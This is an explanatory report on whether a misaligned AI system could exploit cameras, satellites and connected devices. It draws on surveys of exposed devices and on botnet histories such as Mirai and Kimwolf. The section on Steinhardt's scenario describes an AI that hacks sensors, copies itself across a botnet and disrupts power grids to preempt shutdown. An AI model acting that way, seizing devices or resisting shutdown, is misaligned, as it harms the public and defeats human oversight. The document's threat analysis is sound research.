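# Cameras, satellites and connected devices as resources for a misaligned AI system

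## Why would a misaligned AI system want access to cameras and other sensors?

A sensor network is a set of devices that observe the world and transmit what they record. Examples include the cameras above a city's junctions and the satellites a company uses to photograph the Earth. People built these networks for ordinary purposes such as managing traffic, forecasting harvests and watching the front door. Outsiders, mostly criminals and armies, have broken into many of them.

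Researchers who study advanced AI have raised the possibility that an AI system could act against its makers' intentions and take over sensors because what they record is useful to it. Saying that such a system "wants" access describes how it behaves. A chess program "wants" to protect its king in the sense that its moves tend to protect the king, whether or not it feels anything.

### Three kinds of network, and where the data goes

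In an older surveillance system, a cable runs from the camera to a recorder in the same building, and a guard watches a screen. Many newer cameras send their video over the internet to servers that the manufacturer or a cloud company runs, and the owner watches through a phone app. A city may bring thousands of feeds together in one control room. Somebody else might get at the video through the camera, recorder, server or app.

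Satellite images take a longer route. The operator sends the satellite instructions about what to photograph. The satellite stores the image and transmits it when a ground station is within range. Computers on the ground then correct the image and file it in an archive, and the customer downloads it. This chain is the imagery pipeline. A single satellite in low orbit passes over a place and can't take the same picture again for hours or days. Satellites therefore cover wide areas at intervals, unlike a street camera, which gives a continuous view of one corner.

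Internet of Things (IoT) devices are everyday objects with a processor and a network connection, such as routers, TV boxes, doorbells and robot vacuums. Home cameras are IoT devices too, so the categories overlap. A robot vacuum may build a map of the rooms it cleans and send it through the home router to the manufacturer's fleet platform, the central servers the company uses to manage every unit it has sold. The owner's app usually connects to those servers, not to the vacuum. Many IoT devices have no camera or microphone, but an intruder can still run software on them or send traffic through them.

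A device can be exposed, vulnerable or compromised, and the three terms are easy to confuse. A camera over a shop's back door is *exposed* if anyone on the internet can reach it, for instance because its login page opens on any computer. An exposed camera may still keep strangers out if it has a good password and up-to-date software. A camera is *vulnerable* if its software has a known flaw or its password is guessable, even if it isn't exposed because its router blocks outside connections. It is *compromised* once an outsider has taken control of it, so a count of exposed cameras doesn't measure how many have been broken into.

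### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train AI systems on data and feedback and cannot fully predict the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of the evidence, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers.

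The same review reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which nobody any longer controls one or several general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a less demanding definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition, but prefers the stricter one because it is useful for planning. Emergency responders can still help when regaining control is extremely costly, whereas only prevention helps when it is impossible.

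Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. They graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The studies only cover models up to mid-2025, which are well behind the current ones. Experts remain split. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

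### Why information helps with almost any goal

The usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI system to seek information is an argument called instrumental convergence. Some things are useful whatever one's final goals are, so an observer who doesn't know a system's final goals can still guess some of its intermediate ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. He lists several commonly proposed intermediate goals, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and acquiring information. He treats the last two as ways of gaining power, in the broad sense of being able to achieve one's goals.

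Decision theory puts a number on the usefulness of information:

value of information = expected result of the best choice made with it − expected result of the best choice made without it

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two streets, one of which is closed today, with equal probability. Arriving on time is worth 10 points and arriving late is worth 4. If the robot chooses without looking, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. If it checks a traffic camera first, it can choose the open street and get 10, so checking is worth 3 points. If neither street were ever closed, checking would be worth nothing. In this simple model, the value of checking is never negative, because the robot can always ignore what it sees. But an intruder needs effort to get access to the camera and risks discovery, which can outweigh the value of the information.

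A misaligned AI could want access to sensors without having anything like curiosity. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an advanced AI could get all the benefits humans get from curiosity by estimating how valuable a piece of information is likely to be and seeking it when the estimate is high. The AI could even learn to check odd things as a rule, because such checks have proved useful before.

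Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading informal and mathematical defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the claim that power-seeking AI threatens human existence. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, models ignorance of an agent's aims by drawing them at random, and finds that power is a convergent goal. But he also proves that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing its aims, so the result often can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

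The argument that some misaligned AI systems would want access to cameras requires weaker assumptions than the argument that they would cause human extinction. It only requires that some of these systems, in some situations, would achieve their aims better if they could see more, which seems hard to deny. It is less certain that the access would be useful enough to be worth stealing. For example, a system whose aims don't depend on events in a particular town gains nothing from that town's cameras.

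### Two meanings of situational awareness

AI researchers mostly use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers can modify it, and whether it is being tested or is in real use. The evidence that models have this knowledge is disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues rated the property "weakly implausible" based on the studies they reviewed, partly because those studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Neither finding addresses whether a model knows what is happening in a physical place, such as a street.

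The older meaning of "situational awareness" comes from the study of pilots and soldiers, and it is the one that matters for sensors. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perceiving the things around one, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A camera at a level crossing, for example, supplies only images, which are the input to the first level. An AI system using them might perceive that the barrier is down and nine cars are waiting, understand that a train has broken down across the road, and project that the queue will reach the next junction within ten minutes and block the buses there.

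*Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of self-driving cars, applies the same three levels to vehicles that perceive through cameras, radar and laser scanners. Errors at the first level carry through to the higher levels. The survey notes that these sensors can be fooled, and that a false detection can make the car brake hard for no reason.

### Steinhardt's scenario

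In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published four short scenarios of AI catastrophe, the first of which is about information. It assumes a system with superhuman skill at programming and hacking and at least human-level planning. At the time, his median estimate for when such a system would arrive was 2035.

The scenario depends on the idea of an unwanted drive, which comes from Steinhardt's companion essay, *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*. An unwanted drive is a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards a bad outcome and that nobody deliberately built in. When a chatbot invents a fact, that is unwanted behaviour, and it becomes a drive if the chatbot keeps insisting on the invention and works to convince a doubting user. Steinhardt expects most drives to limit themselves, since a drive that took over a model's behaviour would have scored badly in training. He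 allows for exceptions, including drives so consistently useful that training never limits them, and one of his examples is modelling the world.

In one story, developers train a model to look up whatever it needs for a task and, for safety, to do so only when a request calls for it. A user then asks for every fact it can find in physics. The model stops after five or ten, but the user eventually gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for weeks. Because a language model bases each new output partly on its earlier ones, and a very long run of those now consists of gathering information, its drive to gather more grows stronger than its safety training.

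More computers would mean faster gathering, so the system breaks into machines with suitable processors and runs thousands of copies of itself. In an appendix, Steinhardt estimates how large a botnet (a network of compromised devices under one operator's command) this might take. The system also hacks into messaging servers and a large number of sensors, including surveillance cameras. It eventually infers that people will find out and shut it down, which would end the gathering, so it preempts them by disrupting power grids, communications and defence systems. The surveillance, together with the copies' speed and ability to share what they learn, also lets the system react to human plans faster than people can form them. Steinhardt concludes only that humanity's survival "doesn't feel like a safe bet".

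He gave each of the four scenarios a 3% to 20% probability that "something like it" is possible. For one to happen, he notes, a capable enough system would also have to attempt it and succeed. He considered each scenario too specific to be likely, and he ranked this one third of the four for plausibility.

One reader of the post observed that continuing a pattern of past outputs differs from inventing a new way to get information, and that the scenario requires the same mechanism to do both. Another thought that an agent collecting data out in the world would become easier to notice as it grew. Steinhardt also largely assumes that the cameras would be valuable, though he works through the computing power in some detail.

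### What would have to be true

For captured sensors to matter as they do in that story, three conditions have to hold together.

The system must gain access to enough devices in useful places, or to the servers those devices connect to, and keep that access long enough to benefit before someone notices.

The system must also make sense of the data, and more images do not automatically improve understanding. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness*, a chapter on helmet-mounted displays for infantry, warns that a soldier can go from too little information to too much, and that a better picture of the wider area may reduce awareness of what is close by. Software does not have a soldier's memory limits, but a person or program still has to find the few seconds that matter in weeks of uneventful footage. In the National Academies' 2022 report, the committee adds that an AI system needs causal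 models to project what comes next, and ways to handle uncertain and missing data.

Finally, the system must be able to act on what it learns. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists ways an AI system could act without a body, including recruiting human allies, earning money and operating robots or military equipment remotely. The captured devices may also provide leverage, which here means the ability to use them to disrupt, coerce, hide or gain resources.

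The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three factors for loss of control in general: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. These are the nearest published parallel to the conditions for sensors, which assume the propensity and concern what a system would gain if it tried to get access.

No misaligned AI system is publicly known to have used a sensor network, so most of the evidence on all three conditions comes from human intruders. Their attacks are good evidence of how well devices resist intrusion, but weaker evidence on the third condition, because an army that hacks a camera already has analysts to watch the footage and weapons to fire, while an AI system would have to find its own equivalents.

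## How many cameras and connected devices are open to outsiders?

To use other people's cameras for surveillance, an intruder needs access to enough of them in useful places. Nobody knows exactly how many cameras and other connected devices outsiders could get into. Published figures range from a few thousand to several million, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

### How an internet-wide survey works

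Anything that communicates directly over the internet has a numerical address. The older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4 billion addresses, few enough for a program to send a short message to every one. When a device replies, the program opens a connection and records what comes back, such as a login page with a manufacturer's name on it. It then compares this with a library of known replies to identify the type of device, such as a camera or printer, and sometimes its software version.

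At this point the researcher knows that the device is exposed, but not whether a stranger could get any further. Some researchers stop there for ethical reasons. Others check whether the camera will send a picture without a password. A few try common passwords, and Japan changed its law to let a public institute do this. Much of the variation between published counts comes from these differences in how far researchers test.

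Several companies continuously survey the internet for connected devices and let customers search the results. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe their own company's survey and compare it with four rivals. A device can offer services on any of about 65,000 numbered channels, called ports, and Censys takes about nine months to scan them all. The team estimates that at any moment Censys detects 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports, so its survey can easily miss a camera on an unusual port.

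Old and duplicate records, by contrast, inflate the total. ZoomEye, a rival of Censys, listed 3.5 billion services, but only about 10% of those sampled still answered. About a third of the records from Fofa, another rival, were duplicates. Censys has an obvious interest in these comparisons, but the problem of old records doesn't depend on which company does best.

### What the surveys miss and what they count by mistake

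Most household devices don't show up in an IPv4 survey. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so a home usually has only one, which the router shares among the laptops, televisions and cameras indoors. By default, the router drops incoming messages that none of these devices asked for. Nobody designed this as a security measure, but it has stopped outsiders from connecting to most household devices. Cameras are a common exception, because owners often set the router to let connections through to them.

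The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every device its own, so this accidental barrier disappears unless the router has a working firewall. About half of Google's users now connect over IPv6. Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025), in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, looked for devices inside homes using IPv6 and got replies from 14.9 million indoor addresses in 144 countries. In about two-thirds of the homes where they could check, the indoor address seemed to belong to the router itself, so the total isn't a count of separate gadgets. About 2.8 million of the indoor addresses offered at least one service that a stranger could connect to, and more than 10,000 ran remote-login software with serious known flaws.

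The indoor devices included 4,659 cameras made by Dahua, 69% of them in Brazil and 20% in Romania. The researchers then searched for the same kind of login page on Shodan, a long-established search engine for connected devices, and got no results. Rye and colleagues consider all their totals underestimates because they deliberately limited where they looked.

Other errors inflate the count. Security researchers set up decoys, called honeypots, that imitate badly protected devices to attract and study intruders, and a survey can easily mistake them for real devices. To compare their printers with Shodan's, Rye and colleagues started with 39,733 Shodan records of HP printers and had 4,130 left after removing probable decoys and duplicates. Three serial numbers accounted for over 16,000 of the records, and each appeared in at least 22 countries.

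Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, found a similar problem when counting exposed servers that hospitals and clinics use to store and exchange medical scans. Removing decoys and other false readings cut the count by 39%, to 3,979. All of these accepted a stranger's connection without a password, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an intruder could exploit remotely. The researchers never requested patient images from the servers, so the study doesn't establish how many would have released them.

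Changing addresses can make a count too high or too low. Some internet providers give each home a new address as often as every 24 hours, so a week-long survey could count one camera several times, or return to an address and find a neighbour's device there. A device that is off when the scan reaches it isn't counted. Yaben and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 address space three times, partly because clinics often run the software they were looking for on ordinary computers that aren't always on. Scanning faster doesn't solve the problem, because networks that notice heavy scanning tend to block it.

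### Bitsight's 40,000 open cameras

*Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet* (Cruz, 2025) reports that researchers at Bitsight, a company that sells security monitoring, found more than 40,000 cameras streaming live without protection. Most could be watched by anyone who had the camera's address and a web browser. About 14,000 of the cameras were in the United States. According to SecurityWeek's *40,000 Security Cameras Exposed to Remote Hacking*, Japan came second with roughly 7,000, followed by Austria, Czechia and South Korea with about 2,000 each.

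Bitsight counted a camera as "exposed" only if its researchers could obtain a picture from it, so its count covers a narrower group than the exposed devices in other surveys. Some of the cameras asked for a password on their front page but still sent a snapshot in response to the right kind of request. The researchers didn't guess any passwords. Cruz said in 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* that the total would have been higher if they had, and that the true number is "practically impossible" to know because there are so many makes and models.

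The cameras showed front doors, back gardens and living rooms, as well as office whiteboards, computer screens, factory floors and passengers on public transport. One showed the inside of a data centre. Others showed patients in hospitals or clinics, which Cruz considered the most worrying examples. Some people broadcast a beach or a birdhouse on purpose, and Cruz doesn't estimate how many of the 40,000 feeds are intentional.

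About 79% of the 40,000 cameras were on the networks of telecommunications companies. Bitsight says these are mostly home cameras, which appear there because a home's IP address is registered to its internet provider. SecurityWeek attributes 28.4% of the remaining 8,400 or so to the technology sector, 19.6% to media and entertainment, 11.9% to utilities and 10.6% to education. Utilities' networks therefore have roughly 1,000 open cameras, which may show anything from a control room to a car park. Someone trying to follow events in a particular town could easily find that none of the cameras covered the right street.

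Bitsight also says that the situation hasn't improved since it first warned about it in 2023, but its two published counts can't show whether that is true, because the earlier study counted organisations instead of cameras. In that study, described by Umbelino, Martins and Stone in *Bitsight identifies thousands of organizations using Internet-facing and exposed webcams*, nearly 3% of the organisations that Bitsight tracked had at least one camera or similar device facing the internet, and about one in 12 of those had a device that let outsiders watch or listen. Together, these rates imply that around one in 400 tracked organisations had an open device. Among education organisations with internet-facing devices, nearly one in four had an open one.

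The earlier study also covered doorbells, video recorders and robot vacuums. It looked at organisations' networks, whereas most of the cameras in the 2025 count were probably in homes. According to 404 Media, the oldest and least secure camera systems seem to be disappearing as owners replace them or they break down.

Bitsight benefits when readers worry about their cameras, and Cruz's announcement ends by offering the company's help, so there is good reason to be wary of its claim about the trend. There is less reason to doubt that at least tens of thousands of cameras were open, because the researchers obtained pictures and left out every camera that would have required guessing a password.

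### Weak passwords and old software

A survey from outside a home network can't show how many devices behind the router have guessable passwords or outdated software, so Kumar, Shen and colleagues worked with Avast for *All Things Considered* (2019). Avast's antivirus program let customers check their own home networks. The data, from December 2018, covered 83 million devices in about 15.5 million homes. The program tried around 200 common login combinations on devices that offered certain services and tested for about 50 known flaws.

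The share of devices with guessable passwords varied widely by region, even for products from the same company. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link home routers in North America had a guessable password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Among surveillance devices that still offered an old type of remote login, 10.7% accepted a common password, the highest share of any type of IoT device. Cameras' share of household devices also varied widely by region. In South Asia, more than half of all IoT devices were cameras, although only about 4% of homes had one.

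Kumar and colleagues' data also show how far apart the numbers of vulnerable, exposed and compromised devices can be:

- **Vulnerable:** Nearly 47% of homes contained at least one device with a known flaw. Counted by device, the share was only 5.7%.
- **Exposed:** About 3% of homes were visible from the internet, and more than half of those had a known flaw or a weak password.
- **Compromised:** On a single day, 0.37% of the homes checked were sending out traffic of the kind that infected devices use to look for new victims. Some of the infected devices were ordinary Windows computers.

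More than a hundred times as many homes had a known flaw as showed signs of infection. The gap is partly real, because routers shielded most of the flawed devices, but the test also missed any infected devices that weren't searching for others that day. The homes in the sample may also have been safer than average, because they belonged to Windows users whose antivirus software warned them about the problems it found.

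In February 2019, Japan began testing internet-connected devices across the country through its NOTICE project. The project tries several hundred simple or factory-set login combinations on devices that accept login attempts from the internet, according to *Finding vulnerable IoT devices in Japan* by NICT, the public research institute that runs the tests. NICT passes the results to internet providers, which alert the owners. *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* (2024), a Japanese study of the risks of these devices, reports that the project detected up to 10,000 or more vulnerable devices in monthly surveys over five years. The total includes routers and other equipment as well as cameras, but it covers guessable logins, which Bitsight's researchers chose not to test.

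Most of the devices with guessable logins are old. Takashima (2026) reports in symposium slides titled *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* that fewer than 10% of those detected in December 2025 had gone on sale after Japan's security standard for such equipment took effect. The standard doesn't stop every problem. Of the 57 models released since 2020 that the project had detected by January 2025, 45 were certified. Some of these let the owner postpone changing the factory password, while others accepted a weak one. NICT now plans a service that checks networks from the inside, much as Avast's program did.

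Weaknesses can also last a long time, which helps an intruder who needs to keep access. About half of the medical imaging servers that Yaben and colleagues followed showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Telling the people responsible for the servers led to only a modest, short-lived improvement.

Organisations that monitor the traffic compromised devices send provide evidence of actual infection. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from Japan's computer-emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, describes an increase in such traffic from surveillance cameras and video recorders in June and July 2025. The traffic lacked the usual signature of Mirai, a family of malware that infects IoT devices. The report shows that intruders were taking over cameras in Japan, but it doesn't give a total for the country.

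### 40,000 cameras out of 600 million

Bitsight's figure looks tiny beside the number of cameras in use. An essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, puts the number of surveillance cameras in China alone at over 600 million, without giving a source. Dividing one figure by the other gives

40,000 ÷ 600,000,000 ≈ 0.00007, or about 0.007%.

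The 40,000 open cameras across the world amount to one for every 15,000 of the 600 million cameras in a single country. Including other countries' cameras in the total would make the share even smaller. This doesn't show that almost every camera is safe from outsiders.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because Bitsight counted only cameras that its researchers could reach, recognise and get a picture from without guessing a password. The count leaves out cameras with a factory-set password, even if thousands of strangers know it. It also leaves out cameras whose pictures are private but which have an unpatched flaw that could let an intruder take control, and cameras on the newer addressing system that surveys can't find. A camera that sends its video to the manufacturer's servers may be invisible to every survey of this kind, yet open to anyone who breaks into those servers.

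Even if such weaknesses were rare, they could expose far more cameras than Bitsight counted. If 1% of China's cameras had a guessable password, that would be 6 million cameras, or 150 times Bitsight's worldwide total. Kumar and colleagues' rate of 5.7% for known flaws would give about 34 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the 1% is invented and the 5.7% comes from household devices of all kinds in 2018, many of them nothing like a police camera on a closed city network. They show only that a count of open feeds puts almost no upper limit on how many cameras a skilled intruder could get into.

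### Which figure to use

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many cameras show live pictures to anyone? | Over 40,000 worldwide, some of them public on purpose | Cruz |
| How many addresses inside homes offer strangers a service over IPv6? | At least 2.8 million, many of them probably routers | Rye and colleagues |
| How common are known flaws in household devices? | 5.7% of devices and nearly half of homes, in 2018 | Kumar and colleagues |
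| How many exposed devices in one country accept a common password? | Up to 10,000 or more in a monthly survey of Japan | *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* |
| How many medical imaging servers accept a stranger's connection? | 3,979 worldwide | Yaben and colleagues |

These figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other. Comparing counts of the same thing is a fairer test of how much estimates disagree. An earlier worldwide survey that also filtered out decoys found 3,806 medical imaging servers, within 5% of Yaben and colleagues' total.

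Rye and colleagues found 45,129 HP printers over IPv6, eleven times as many as the 4,130 genuine ones in Shodan's IPv4 records, and only three serial numbers appeared in both sets. Each count could be accurate for the part of the internet it covered. Nobody has published a similar comparison for cameras of all makes, so 40,000 is best treated as a rough minimum for the number of cameras that anyone could watch in 2025 without breaking in.

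## What have botnets shown about taking over devices in large numbers?

Criminals have taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and TV boxes, and more recently millions, mostly for their internet connections. The best-known use of a botnet is the denial-of-service attack, in which the devices flood a website or server with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it.

### Measuring Mirai

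Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, is the botnet that researchers have studied most closely. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its first seven months using records from network operators, security companies and Mirai's victims.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that records unsolicited traffic. Mirai searched for new victims by contacting addresses at random, so its messages reached the telescope constantly. They were easy to recognise because, through a shortcut in the code, a normally random number in each message always matched the address being contacted. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion such messages, while chance alone would have produced about 86 in the whole dataset.

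Those messages came from 55.4 million internet addresses, about 90 times the most devices Mirai ever held at once. Home addresses change often, so Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the devices that were actively searching at the start of each hour.

The other records provided information that the telescope couldn't. Internet-wide surveys helped identify the types of device. Decoys and a public malware collection supplied 1,028 samples of Mirai. Akamai, a company that protects websites, ran software that imitated an infected device and recorded the commands it received. Some victims shared the addresses that had attacked them. In two attacks on the journalist Brian Krebs's website, 96% of the sampled addresses had also been searching for devices to infect in Mirai's recognisable way.

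### How 62 passwords captured 600,000 devices

The original Mirai spread by guessing passwords, without exploiting any software flaw. When an infected device found another that offered an old type of remote login, it tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62, many of them factory settings for cameras, video recorders and routers. If one worked, it reported the login to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device, which then started searching too.

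Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours. The number initially doubled about every 75 minutes, which was slower than older worms that attacked ordinary computers, such as Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices' weak processors and connections, Mirai's short password list or a bottleneck in the program that installed it may have slowed Mirai.

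The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

It's hard to say how many of these devices were cameras. Mirai shut down many of the services that surveys use to recognise a device, and the researchers could identify less than a third of the replies they collected. Cameras and recorders made up 36.8% of the infected devices' replies over encrypted web connections, 9.4% over the old remote login and 0.4% over a file-transfer service. One device could appear in several of these groups, so the shares can't be combined into an overall figure. Cameras, recorders and home routers together made up most of what the researchers could identify. Early press reports had described Mirai as mainly a botnet of cameras and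 recorders.

Mirai infections were also concentrated in a few places. On 21 September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of them, and ten internet providers had 44.3%. Colombia accounted for 14% of infections, although it had held only 1.7% of the devices offering the old remote login before Mirai appeared. The researchers think the pattern may reflect which manufacturers sold well in each country. If so, Mirai's operators had little control over where it spread, because that depended on where vulnerable cameras and routers had been sold.

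### The attacks

Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, Mirai's operators ordered 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. One attack on Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks it had suffered since 2012. Bursztein, who co-wrote the Mirai study, recounts in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that Akamai had been protecting the site and had to withdraw.

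On 21 October, attacks on Dyn, a company that translated website names into addresses for many large sites, kept users from reaching Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the real target was probably gaming, because the same operator also attacked PlayStation, Xbox and other game services that day. Press coverage had treated the Dyn attacks as an attempt to take down the internet. About 71% of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched Mirai devices, so other machines may have joined in.

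The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a telecommunications company in Liberia, with 616 attacks. The man behind the attacks later said in court that an unnamed Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to take out its competitors. He also accidentally caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016 that affected 900,000 routers. He had wanted to add the routers to his botnet quietly, but a faulty version of Mirai knocked them offline.

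A single infected device could do very little. OVH, a French hosting company, reported an attack of about 1 terabit per second (a million megabits) from 145,000 devices, which works out at

1,000,000 megabits per second ÷ 145,000 devices ≈ 7 megabits per second per device.

An ordinary home connection can manage that, so the attacks depended on numbers.

### What happened after the code became public

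On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum and announced his retirement. Other people began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the control servers and found 33 groups that shared no infrastructure. They don't claim that each group belonged to a different person, and Bursztein thinks there were fewer operators than groups because some groups attacked the same targets.

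The newcomers added passwords, disguised the program better and found other ways into devices. Between November and February the researchers collected 48 new sets of login details. But extra work on the code didn't reliably bring more success. One group that kept adding passwords came 19th out of 33 when ranked by how often devices at a large American internet provider looked up each group's servers. The top group, which attacked Dyn, showed no sign of having developed its program at all.

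### Why Mirai shrank

Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. Restarts alone can't explain the decline, because a restarted camera still had the same password and anyone could infect it again.

Competition mainly limited individual operators. Mirai removed rival programs from the devices it infected and closed the route it had used to get in. Operators also attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses were targets of Mirai attacks. But a camera that passed from one Mirai operator to another remained infected, so these fights did less to reduce the total number of infected devices.

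Action by internet providers fits the figures better. Between September and February, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5%. The number fell by 90% on VNPT's network in Vietnam and by 80% on Claro's in Brazil. Together, the three networks account for 30% of the total drop. Such steep falls in particular networks suggest that someone there blocked the traffic or cleaned up the devices, though the researchers had no direct confirmation. Deutsche Telekom's case is clearer, because it could send its routers a fix automatically, and the November peak soon faded.

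The arrests came too late to explain much of this. Police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker on 23 February 2017, five days before the end of the period the study covers, and Mirai's original authors pleaded guilty later. Arrests may still have discouraged others.

Attackers still break into devices through weak passwords, as the earlier botnets did. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which studies attacks on decoy systems, traced one intrusion to a video recorder in Spain that served eight surveillance cameras. The recorder had logged in to the decoy with a trivial password and run ten commands in about two seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them.

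### From 600,000 devices to several million

In 2016, home routers kept the Mirai botnet from reaching most household devices. Kimwolf, a botnet that grew rapidly in late 2025, got past them. Krebs on Security (2026) explains how, drawing largely on the work of Benjamin Brundage, who runs the security firm Synthient.

Kimwolf spread through residential proxies, which are household devices that relay other people's internet traffic so that it seems to come from that home. Companies sell access to millions of them. The proxy software often comes hidden in a phone app or already installed on a cheap TV box, and the owner may not know it is there. IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy company, failed to stop users of its service from reaching other devices in the same home as the proxy, and many of the TV boxes and digital photo frames there accepted instructions without a password. A visitor's phone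 could therefore expose a home network to attackers if one of its apps contained the proxy software.

IPIDEA has since closed this route, but Kimwolf suggests that routers protect the flawed devices Kumar and colleagues found in so many homes less than previously thought, because an intruder already on the home network can try to break into all of them.

Synthient counted more than 2 million devices infected by Kimwolf, two-thirds of them TV boxes. XLab, a Chinese research team, put the number at 1.8 million or more. It had seen 2.7 million IP addresses but, like the Mirai researchers, did not count each address as a device. After a takedown cut off Kimwolf's control servers, Brundage saw the botnet recover from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days.

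Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, an older botnet whose size is very uncertain. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) estimated that Aisuru had 1 to 4 million infected devices in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, published by a company that protects websites from attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* records an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, 50 times the peak of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Cloudflare attributed the attack to Aisuru and Kimwolf, according to PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026).

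On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four together contained over 3 million devices, mostly recorders, webcams, routers and similar equipment. The operators had sold access to other criminals, and some of the attackers demanded money from their victims. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack orders. The two main suspects in the Kimwolf case were 22 and 15 years old, according to Krebs on Security (2026). By the time of the operation, other botnets had copied Kimwolf's method of reaching devices in homes and were competing for the same devices.

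Cloudflare's attack counts are mixed evidence on whether the takedown worked. In its half-year report, Cloudflare (2026) said its network stopped 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. The sharp rise came after the takedown, while attackers were switching from botnet floods to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks of that size in the third quarter and suggests that the police action may explain the fall, but the delay of several months makes that hard to judge. New botnets had appeared in the meantime, and one attack by Mirai-type devices in August lasted almost 50 hours.

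### GreedyRat

Operators who avoid spectacular attacks can last much longer. On 30 November 2026, XLab described GreedyRat, a botnet of cheap TV boxes that had been running for at least four years. According to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026), its operators mainly sell the box owners' bandwidth through legitimate companies that pay people to share their connections. A typical box runs six to eight of these companies' programs at once, with names that make them look like parts of the system.

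XLab estimates that the botnet has more than 100,000 active devices a day, a figure it calls conservative, and brings in around 500,000 yuan a month, or roughly 5 yuan per device. One of the operators' own accounts showed over 450,000 active devices in September.

XLab and its partners took over one of GreedyRat's main control domains on 9 November, but they expect the interruption to be temporary. The operators can still send new software through the boxes' update channel, so unlike Mirai's operators, they don't have to find and infect every device again after losing a server.

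The figures for these botnets come from very different methods, so only their rough sizes are comparable. The table includes Vo1d, another botnet of TV boxes. Its peak size comes from heise online's *New version of Vo1d botnet on hundreds of thousands of devices*.

| Botnet | Published size | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, November 2016 | 600,000 | Devices searching for victims at the start of an hour | Antonakakis and colleagues |
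| Vo1d, 2024–2025 | About 1.6 million | Peak of active devices | heise online |
| Aisuru, 2025 | 1 to 4 million | Estimate by a company that blocks its attacks | Yoachimik and Pacheco |
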